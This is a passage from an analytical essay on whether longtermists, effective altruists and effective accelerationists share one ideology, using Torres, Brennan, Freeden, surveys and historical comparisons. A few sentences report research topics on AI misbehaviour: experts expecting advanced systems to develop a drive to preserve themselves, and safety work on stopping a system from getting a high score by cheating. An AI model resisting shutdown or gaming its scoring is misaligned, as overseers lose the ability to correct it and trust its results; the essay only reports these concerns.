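Torres's strongest evidence that the disagreement is small comes from doomers. Someone asked on Twitter whether there was an "e/acc" for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons and a few other dangers. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, answered that the usual term for that kind of e/acc was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI.

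These are two people, and neither was speaking for a movement. If their views are typical, the two movements agree about a long list of technologies but disagree about AGI, which both think may be the most important technology anyone ever builds. If one side is convinced that AGI will lead to disaster, their agreement about the other technologies won't seem very important.

Verdon came close to accepting Torres's description. In an interview earlier in 2023, he said that "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things" and that both cared about "civilization and the benefit of all". He said they diverged mainly over AI, which he considered an enormous force for good, while others obsessed over "fictitious stories" of doom. This is useful evidence because Verdon usually had an interest in making e/acc sound new. But almost any politician would claim to care about the benefit of all, and Verdon said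 in the same answer that the two movements were optimizing for different things.

The disagreement about regulation rests partly on an economic argument. Torres says on Tech Won't Save Us that many longtermists started out as libertarians but changed their minds about some technologies, partly because Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. If one company spent a billion dollars deflecting an asteroid, its competitors would survive too, so each company would prefer to let another pay. Markets therefore provide too little protection. Many accelerationists deny that the danger exists, and others expect competition to deal with it.

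How similar the two movements look depends on which questions people use to compare them. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 10, are invented but roughly consistent with Torres's own descriptions.

| | Wants a vast posthuman future | Worries about AI's present harms | Thinks AGI could kill everyone | Wants governments to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
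| Longtermist AI safety advocates | 9 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| AI ethicists | 1 | 10 | 2 | 9 |

On a map of the first two questions, accelerationists and safety advocates differ by 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so they are √(0² + 1²) = 1 apart. Accelerationists and AI ethicists are 12 apart. These distances closely match Torres's view of the three groups.

On a map of the last two questions, accelerationists are √(8² + 7²), or about 10.6, from safety advocates and only about 8.1 from AI ethicists. Safety advocates are closest to the ethicists. If all four questions count equally, accelerationists and safety advocates are again the closest pair, but they are 10.7 apart, compared with 13.3 between safety advocates and ethicists. The ratio between those distances is far smaller than the ratio of three feet to an inch.

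None of these maps is the correct one. A historian of ideas might reasonably use the first, while a senator voting on an AI bill would care more about the second. Torres's map fairly depicts what the two sides hope will happen over the next million years, but it leaves out most of what they are trying to get governments to do now.

### Shared beliefs or a shared conversation

The best-known critique of the acronym, Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, appeared in 2024 in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to EA. Brennan thinks Torres has noticed a real similarity. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but they can only have this argument because both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will strongly shape it, and that our descendants can and should spread across the stars.

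Brennan compares this to American politics. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both want citizens to elect their leaders and think people may criticize the government. Someone explaining these shared beliefs to the peasant would call them liberal democracy. In the same way, Brennan says, the TESCREAL concept can help outsiders follow Silicon Valley arguments whose participants rarely spell out what they take for granted.

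Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist might find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing but have no interest in becoming posthuman. She would read the same papers as a transhumanist and perhaps work in the same office. Knowing that she belongs to one of the movements isn't enough to conclude that she belongs to the others.

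This is a good objection to careless uses of the acronym, but the comparison with liberal democracy also helps Torres. Republicans and Democrats do share an ideology, if the alternative is feudalism. Brennan and Torres may disagree less about what accelerationists and longtermists have in common than about how much a critic can conclude from it. It is informative to say that both parties are liberal democrats, but it would be silly to conclude that it makes no difference who wins an election.

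Torres partly answered the objection in an FAQ from about the same time, which denied that Torres had ever claimed that everyone who identifies with one of the letters is a "TESCREAList" and said that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare are not. This makes the claim more accurate, but it also means that many effective altruists don't belong to the bundle, even though their movement accounts for two of its eight letters.

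Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar complaint about cosmism. "I've never in my life met a cosmist," he said in 2024, objecting to the suggestion that he was great friends with them. Torres had said on the podcast a year earlier that the C in TESCREAL was included because Goertzel connects cosmism to the race for AGI, and because cosmists and longtermists want practically the same future. Habryka was talking about social ties, while Torres was talking partly about similar ideas. Both could be right, but similar ideas alone don't make people members of a movement.

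Brennan also thinks Torres's own politics affect how Torres sees longtermists and accelerationists. Torres has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". From that position, everyone who wants more technology is on the opposing side, whether they want solar panels or a galaxy full of digital minds. Brennan argues against Torres's alternative by pointing out that half of all children once died before the age of 15, and that premature babies need machines to survive. This argument doesn't show that longtermists and accelerationists are different, though it does suggest why Torres might not be very interested in the differences.

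Other critics are on the left. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, wrote in 2023 that the attack on TESCREAL resembled a conspiracy theory and that the acronym lumped together philosophies with incompatible principles. They want a left-wing futurism, which is hard to reconcile with Torres's description of the whole tradition as "hyper-capitalist". But "conspiracy theory" seems too strong, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky can fit several of the letters without any secret plot. Hughes and Sennesh were still making their case in July 2025, when Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025) included a discussion of what is wrong with the acronym.

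The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't address the complaint about history. Alan Turing was writing about thinking machines in 1950, decades before the Extropians, and many people who work on AI today want to solve an interesting problem or earn a good salary.

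### The argument in 2026

Torres still held this view of e/acc in 2026. That April, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, which raised tensions between doomers and accelerationists. RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reported the following month that Torres saw both groups as part of "the same futuristic faith", even if they were locked in a "clash of eschatologies", or beliefs about how the world will end.

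Torres compares these movements to religion partly because some early 20th-century transhumanists openly proposed their ideas as a replacement for Christianity, with a heaven that people would build on Earth. Brennan answers that atheists have long looked for purpose in improving the world, and that this is not sinister.

Geoff Shullenberger applied the comparison to companies in the Washington Post in August 2026. He thinks that the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI share a commitment to creating a "quasi-divine superintelligence", and that their rivalry recalls the feuds of "splinter sects". His argument doesn't depend on e/acc. It groups Anthropic, whose chief executive Trump's allies were about to attack as a doomer, with its competitors. But people can hold different religions with equal fervor, so showing that both sides sound religious doesn't show that they believe the same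 things.

### Shared interests instead of shared beliefs

Molly White reaches a similar verdict on the two movements in Citation Needed, but she focuses on the purpose their beliefs serve, while Torres mainly describes the beliefs themselves. She thinks EA and e/acc both put a "thin philosophical veneer" on what powerful people in the technology industry already wanted to do.

If White is right, EA and e/acc could be just as useful to the same industry without sharing an ideology. A tobacco company, for example, might pay one expert to argue that smoking is harmless and another to argue that adults have a right to take dangerous risks. Both experts would help the company sell cigarettes, even though they contradict each other.

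White observes that people who adopt these philosophies often seem to become very rich, and she asks where the former billionaires are who adopted one and then decided that their fortunes were indefensible. She argues that either philosophy can justify almost anything. An effective altruist can take a job at a weapons company in order to donate the salary, and an accelerationist can ignore any harm that the next invention might make up for. Both also encourage people to talk about a superintelligence that will kill or save everyone. This distracts them from artists' rights, biased algorithms and the hidden, badly paid labor behind AI, which suits the companies responsible.

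Her examples include the £15 million that prominent effective altruists spent on a manor in Oxford for conferences, and Andreessen's three mansions in Malibu. She concedes that some effective altruists live modestly and give away a substantial part of their income. These people are a problem for her argument, since a philosophy that costs its followers a tenth of their income every year is a poor excuse for getting rich. Andreessen, by contrast, can follow his philosophy by doing what he already does for a living. Brennan also notes that 80,000 Hours has consistently advised people against taking harmful jobs, however much they might donate.

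Torres sometimes argues the way White does. On Tech Won't Save Us, Torres suggested that Musk had wanted to colonize space anyway, perhaps because of a boyhood fantasy, and then noticed that longtermists had developed a moral justification for it. If so, Musk's enthusiasm shows how useful longtermism was to him but isn't evidence that it shaped his plans.

The industry's interests also conflict. Paris Marx, the podcast's host, pointed out that Andreessen invests in start-ups and would lose money if regulation protected large companies such as Google and Microsoft. An expensive licensing system for AI might help a company that could afford the lawyers and ruin one with ten employees. Self-interest could therefore help explain why the two camps fight, as well as what they have in common.

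White's argument works best against people who build AI and get rich from it while warning that it might kill everyone. She notes that many effective altruists want AI developed more slowly but still want it developed. Her argument is much weaker against someone like Yudkowsky, who wants the research to stop, because no AI company could profit from that.

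## The argument that their opposition rules out one ideology

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants governments to stop companies from building more powerful AI, and Guillaume Verdon wants companies to build it as fast as they can. Émile Torres considers this a family dispute. Someone who finds that hard to believe could argue:

1. An ideology guides action.
2. AI safety advocates and accelerationists recommend opposite actions on AGI, which both consider the most important issue of our time.
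3. Each movement defines itself partly by rejecting the other.
4. Therefore, they do not share an ideology.

The Oxford political theorist Michael Freeden gives some support to the argument's starting point in *Political Philosophy and Ideology* (2018). He argues that moral philosophers design solutions to public problems, but only ideologies turn such ideas into policy. If so, what the two sides want governments to do about AI now matters at least as much as what they hope will happen in a million years.

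### Opposite actions from the same beliefs

People who share an ideology can recommend opposite actions if they disagree about the facts. The Bolsheviks and Mensheviks were both Marxists, but in 1917 they disagreed about the most important question either group faced. The Bolsheviks wanted to seize power in Russia immediately, while most Mensheviks thought the country had to go through a long period of capitalism first.

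Torres wrote in Truthdig that the most significant difference between accelerationists and their opponents is how risky they think AGI is. If that is the only difference, both sides want the same outcome and disagree about whether building AGI is a safe way to reach it.

One way to check is to suppose both sides agreed that AGI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, that a two-year pause would cut this to 5 percent, and that governments could enforce the pause without becoming tyrannical. A longtermist would support the pause. Marc Andreessen, who argues for speed by counting the deaths AI could prevent, should support it too. The pause would save 400 million of the world's 8 billion people on average. About 120 million people would die during the two years, so the pause would still save more lives than it lost even if AI could have prevented all of those deaths.

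But someone who took the July 2022 notes literally might still refuse if he expected machines to keep growing after replacing people. He would disagree with longtermists about what is valuable, and no fact about AI would settle that disagreement.

Andreessen might also say that governments could never enforce a pause without causing harm. This is a factual belief if evidence could change his mind. If no evidence could, distrust of government is part of his ideology, and he and the longtermist disagree about more than how large the risk is.

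Only e/acc defines itself by rejecting the other movement. Its founders took their name from EA, which effective altruists had named more than ten years earlier. People can also define themselves by what they reject without leaving the tradition they are arguing with. Protestants, for example, remained Christians even though their name comes from a protest against the Catholic majority at a German assembly in 1529.

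### Hostility and shared words

Sigmund Freud noticed that neighboring peoples, such as the Spanish and the Portuguese or the English and the Scots, often feud with and ridicule each other. He called this "the narcissism of small differences." He thought it was a fairly harmless way for a group to satisfy its members' aggressive impulses, and that it also held the group together. Beff Jezos's story of how e/acc began fits this well, since he said that he and his friends bonded over mocking effective altruists.

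Freud's idea explains how similar groups can be hostile, but hostility doesn't imply similarity. Abolitionists and slave owners hated each other, and their differences were large.

Measurements of hostility also don't show whether opponents have similar beliefs. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared online communities that are for or against AI with communities that discuss AI in general. In the polarized communities, 30.0 percent of posts were toxic (35.6 percent in pro-AI communities and 29.1 percent in anti-AI ones), compared with 4.4 percent in the general ones. Toxic posts in the general communities mostly attacked AI systems and companies, while those in pro-AI communities and the largest anti-AI ones most often attacked the other side. These figures cover much broader groups than EA and e/acc.

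A shared vocabulary is weak evidence that two movements share an ideology, because people need to be talking about the same thing in order to disagree about it. Freeden discusses abortion, on which the highest courts of Germany and the United States took opposed positions in the 1970s. The German court appealed to the dignity of unborn life and the American court to a woman's right to privacy. Both sides of that dispute talk about rights and about when life begins, and they would find it hard to argue without doing so. Longtermists and accelerationists who both talk about the future of consciousness may likewise be taking part in the same argument without sharing an ideology.

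People with different politics often make even arguments of the same form. Freeden considers Patrick Henry's "give me liberty or give me death" structurally no different from the philosopher John Rawls's claim that justice is the first virtue of social institutions. Each man ranks one value above others, as does a fascist who puts the nation first. EA puts well-being first and the e/acc of the July 2022 notes puts energy first, so they share this form of argument with nearly every ideology.

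### Freeden's account of ideologies

Freeden thinks that an ideology is an arrangement of many concepts, and that each concept gets part of its meaning from the others around it. For example, liberty means something different to someone who connects it with developing one's individuality than to someone who connects it with accumulating unlimited property.

He divides these concepts into core, adjacent and peripheral ones. The historian Edmund Neill illustrates this with socialism in *Political Ideologies*. Equality and community are almost always core concepts. Class is adjacent because it is often important but less essential, and economic efficiency is peripheral because only some socialists aim for it. The arrangement also helps people settle what a disputed word means, such as whether "equality" refers to opportunities or outcomes.

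Here is one way to apply this to the movements in question:

| | Core | Adjacent | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | Doing the most good, impartial concern for well-being, evidence | Comparing causes, giving, moral uncertainty | Bednets, cages for hens, AI safety |
| Longtermism | The moral importance of future people, the size of the possible future | Existential risk, AI safety, international cooperation | A six-month pause, particular AI bills |
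| Effective accelerationism | Growth, competition, technocapital | Spreading consciousness, settling space, the Kardashev scale | Open-source models, nuclear power, opposition to particular AI bills |

These placements are open to dispute, but one can test them by removing a concept and asking whether the movement would survive. If everyone agreed that AI was harmless, effective altruists would still buy bednets and longtermists would still worry about pandemics. If effective altruists stopped caring about well-being, they would no longer fit William MacAskill's definition.

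E/acc does not need a view about the far future. Andreessen's definition, which Jezos accepted, required only support for technology and economic growth. If e/acc dropped its support for markets, however, it would look more like the left-wing accelerationism of Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams.

O'Neill and colleagues list four of e/acc's main arguments: everything good comes from growth, free markets are the best way to organize a technological society, human wants are infinite, and intelligence and energy use should drive each other upward forever. A longtermist could reject all four. She could also accept one or two, for example if she thought markets usually worked well, but her longtermism wouldn't depend on them.

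Longtermists and accelerationists give different weight to the beliefs they share, which is a problem for the view that they hold a single ideology. The vast future is the main reason to be a longtermist, while many accelerationists find it inspiring but not essential. Competition is central to e/acc, whereas longtermists judge it by whether it makes catastrophe more or less likely.

The meaning of a word also depends on which concepts an ideology connects it with. Longtermists connect "safety" with oversight, so they think a company should demonstrate it before releasing a dangerous model. Verdon connects it with competition and treats it mostly as a quality that customers will pay for.

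Neill adds that every ideology needs a theory of how history changes. Adam Smith gave early liberals an optimistic one, in which societies progressed from hunting to herding, farming and finally commerce. The founders of e/acc are similarly confident in commerce, and also appeal to thermodynamics. Longtermists think progress is much less secure and that a few bad decisions could end it permanently.

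Torres could reasonably reply that longtermists and accelerationists may be the regulating and free-market wings of one futurist ideology. As Freeden points out, liberalism has for well over a century included people who give different weights to markets and welfare.

For Torres to be right that the two movements are wings of one ideology, they would need a common core, and the best candidate is the vision of a vast posthuman future. That vision was close to the center of Swarthy's first post, which was concerned with preserving consciousness. Torres's case is therefore stronger for the e/acc of May 2022 than for the version Andreessen joined.

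Such quick change in a core fits the account in Freeden's *Ideology* (2023). Freeden thinks that core concepts used to change slowly but have lost much of their hold now that people spread ideologies through short messages. He doesn't think an exact number of tweets turns a message into an ideology. He also notes that ideas now pass easily between ideologies without making them converge. For example, socialists, liberals and some conservatives all talk about equality of opportunity. These are reasons to be cautious about assigning a fixed core to e/acc, which began on Twitter.

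### Four tests and three older disputes

One way to decide whether two groups share an ideology is to compare their core concepts. Other ways are to ask whether they have a common origin, recommend the same actions, or recognize each other as part of the same tradition. Three older disputes, whose answers most people now agree on, help show how reliable these tests are.

Marx's relationship to Hegel is the most famous case of a thinker turning another's ideas upside down. Hegel saw history as the gradual development of reason and freedom. Neill counts Hegel as a liberal because he considered markets and private property building blocks of freedom, though he also gave the state a vital role. Marx kept the idea that history advances through conflict, but he thought the way people produce things drives it. In a passage Freeden quotes, Marx and Engels contrast themselves with a German philosophy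 that "descends from heaven to earth". Marx later said he had found Hegel's method standing on its head and turned it the right way up. He openly called himself Hegel's pupil, but he wanted to abolish private ownership of industry, and hardly anyone would say the two men shared an ideology.

Protestants and Catholics fought wars that killed millions of people. Luther called the pope the Antichrist. Yet both sides believed in the Trinity and the resurrection, recited many of the same creeds and read mostly the same Bible. In 1999 the Catholic Church and the Lutheran World Federation declared that they had reached a common understanding of justification, the doctrine of how sinners come to be right with God, which had been central to the original quarrel. Most people would call them branches of one religion. (A religion isn't exactly an ideology, and Neill dates political ideologies only to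 the 18th century, but the same tests apply.)

Left and right accelerationists both started from Deleuze and Guattari but disagreed about whether acceleration required capitalism. In Freeden's terms, they linked "acceleration" to different adjacent concepts. Their politics were opposed, even though they shared a label and perhaps a subculture.

| | Common origin | Common core concepts | Common prescriptions | Mutual recognition | Usual verdict |
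|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegel and Marx | Yes | Few | Opposed on private property | Marx admitted the debt; Hegel died when Marx was 13 | Two ideologies |
| Protestants and Catholics | Yes | Mostly | Opposed on the pope and the Mass | Rarely at first, widely now | One religion |
| Left and right accelerationists | Yes | Some | Opposed on capitalism | As rivals under one label | Two kinds of politics |
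| Longtermists and e/acc | Partly | Some, in different places | Opposed on AGI, similar on much other technology | Usually not, with exceptions | Disputed |
| EA as a whole and e/acc | Very little | Very few | Opposed mainly on AI | Usually not | Disputed |

All three of the older pairs had a common origin, and each pair disagreed about what to do on the question they were fighting over, so neither a common origin nor opposite prescriptions can separate the cases. This weakens the argument from opposition, because Protestants and Catholics meet its conditions about as well as Marx and Hegel do.

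Recognition can change even when most beliefs stay the same. Catholics and Lutherans accept each other as Christians far more readily than they did in 1600, though neither church has replaced its creeds. People may also withhold recognition out of pride. Xenogothic, who writes about the older accelerationism, calls e/acc "rubbish" and "a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". The description may be fair, but Xenogothic also has a reason to keep newcomers from taking the name.

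Only comparing core concepts gives the usual verdict in all three older cases. But three cases aren't many, and it is easy to choose which concepts count as core after learning the verdict. A Catholic in 1600 might have insisted that the pope's authority was as central as the Trinity, and so concluded that Protestants had a different religion.

If core concepts are the best test, longtermism and e/acc are probably different ideologies because of where they place growth, competition and future people, not because of how much their supporters dislike each other. Marx's case suggests that two such ideologies can still share a question, since people who reverse an opponent's answer often keep the opponent's question. Freeden thinks Marx and Engels were so occupied with Hegel's idea of consciousness that they neglected what ordinary people actually thought. E/acc's founders likewise accepted that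 AI and the far future of civilization were the things to argue about, so they had little to say about biased algorithms or badly paid workers.

### What researchers have measured

Freeden complains that Marx and Engels wrote on behalf of the working class but rarely examined its ideas. Critics who classify e/acc from a few texts by Verdon and Andreessen risk a similar mistake, because thousands of people used the label without writing a manifesto. A survey of these people or a study of their posts would help, but none appears to have measured how much the views of effective altruists and accelerationists differ, though several studies have measured related questions.

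Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, partly because online debate had become tribal, with people calling each other "doomer" and "accelerationist". Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 percent answered. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, and Field looked for answers that tended to go together.

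Field found two clusters of people. Those in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted AGI sooner. Those in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than a tool, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. They knew more about AI safety research and were more likely to work in it.

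E/acc's founders fit neither cluster, though the two may sound like e/acc and its opponents. Like the first group, they want AGI as soon as possible, but like the second, they expect intelligence to leave biology behind and compare AI to an evolving species. Someone who thinks AI will only ever be a tool has no reason to expect it to carry consciousness to the stars.

The clusters are also fairly loose. Field connected two beliefs if the correlation between them was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At a correlation of 0.25, answers to one question account for only about 6 percent of the variation in answers to the other (0.25² = 0.0625), though some connections were stronger.

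The experts mostly agreed on some questions. About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Engineers and researchers in industry rejected that last statement slightly more firmly than safety researchers did, with average scores of 1.86 and 2.14, but safety researchers made up only 9 percent of the sample, or about ten people, so this gap could easily be chance. Field didn't ask anyone whether they identified with EA or e/acc.

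*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) is a large-scale analysis of how separate AI safety and AI ethics have become as research fields. The comparison leaves out e/acc because it is not a research field. The paper describes AI safety as heavily influenced by EA and traces it from philosophers such as Nick Bostrom to a technical agenda of five problems. These include how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects and how to stop it from getting a high score by cheating. An accelerationist who wanted reliable products could work on either problem without accepting any of EA's moral views.

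*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* comes closer to placing the two groups in a single culture. It describes LessWrong as one of many hubs in a networked culture interested in rapidly advancing AI, and accelerationism as another important node in it. But it doesn't measure how many people belong to both groups or how much they agree. Pérez-Urbina scores texts by people in AI, but the scores measure trust in technology, and a longtermist can also trust technology a great deal.

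A more useful survey would put the same questions to effective altruists, accelerationists, AI ethicists and engineers outside these groups. If effective altruists and accelerationists agreed much more with each other than with the other engineers about the value of a posthuman future, that would support Torres. If the other engineers gave much the same answers, the shared beliefs would show only that all of them work with technology.

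### Views that don't fit two camps

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, say that views on AI are plural and object to sorting people into two camps. They criticize the division between people who worry about AI's present social harms and people who worry about losing control of it, not the one between EA and e/acc. They mention e/acc and d/acc as examples of further groups, along with regulators, the open-source community, AI security professionals, libertarians and people in what they call the majority world. In 2024 they knew of no comprehensive map of these views.

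They list nine questions on which people disagree, such as whether AI will soon be able to do most economically useful work, whether concentrated power in AI companies is undemocratic, and whether open models will be very dangerous. If each question had only two answers, there would be 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers, and two camps could represent only two of them.

People's answers are not independent. Someone who expects AI to remain weak is unlikely to fear open models. Bristow and colleagues accept that some answers may go together, and Field's two clusters suggest that they do. But such a tendency allows many exceptions. Vitalik Buterin, for instance, fears both uncontrolled AI and a world government.

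Their own comparison also complicates Torres's picture. They find that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about losing control both want stronger regulation, support many of the same policy proposals, and think that technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously. On these points, safety advocates agree with the critics whom Torres places far from them, and disagree with most accelerationists.

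Bristow and colleagues worry that sorting people into camps makes conflict worse. It makes stereotypes easier to believe and leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who agree with the other side about something and can explain that view to their own side. Emmett Shear, the self-described doomer who sided with e/acc on nearly everything else, is one such person.

The plural view is a useful objection to both arguments about ideology, since each treats a varied group as if its members all agreed. But a group can be real even if its members disagree. Social democrats disagree about nuclear power, immigration and taxes, and they still differ on average from conservatives. Someone can accept everything Bristow and colleagues say and still ask whether the typical longtermist and the typical accelerationist have the same ideology.

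### One lineage and two ideologies

A compromise is that longtermists and accelerationists share an intellectual lineage but have two political ideologies. Freeden's distinction between philosophy and ideology helps explain this. Philosophers and futurists can develop a picture of the world that different groups then turn into opposed policies. In the 1830s and 1840s, for example, Hegel's conservative followers used his philosophy to defend the Prussian state, while his radical followers used it to attack that state.

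If this position is correct, Torres can be right about much of the history and the dispute over AI policy can still be substantive. The position also fits Yudkowsky's change of mind about superintelligence.

Longtermism and e/acc have overlapping ancestors rather than one lineage, because each side also has ancestors that the other lacks, such as Peter Singer for EA and Land for e/acc. The overlap matters much only if it is fairly recent and specific, since almost any two modern ideologies have some common ancestor. Neill, for example, traces liberalism, conservatism and socialism to the period of the Enlightenment, industrialization and the French Revolution.

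Calling the two movements ideologies may also be too generous. Freeden (1998), in *Is Nationalism a Distinct Ideology?*, considers whether nationalism is a "thin-centred" ideology, one with a core of its own but too few ideas to answer most political questions, such as how to run hospitals or schools. He concludes that nationalism usually makes more sense as an addition to a fuller "host" ideology, such as liberalism, conservatism or fascism.

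E/acc has the same gap. Its founders said a good deal about energy and regulation, but their notes give no guidance on pensions or abortion. This may help explain why it attracted people from both the left and the right. If Xenogothic is correct, e/acc's host ideology is free-market liberalism, which is much older than EA. The thermodynamics would then be an optional addition for supporters such as Andreessen.

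EA may not be an ideology. Even *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in Radical Philosophy, applies the word only to longtermism and calls EA a philanthropic program inspired by utilitarianism. A socialist and a conservative could both donate to buy malaria bednets. Longtermism is closer to a thin ideology, since it gives people a distinctive political priority but leaves most ordinary political questions open.

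If e/acc is thin, its supporters could also adopt another host ideology, such as nationalism. A nationalist might want the government to subsidize a few American AI companies so that the United States reaches AGI first. This could bring AGI sooner, but it would concentrate power and weaken the open competition that Verdon considers essential. Accelerationists who supported the subsidies would be putting speed ahead of competition, while those who opposed them would agree with many safety advocates on this point.
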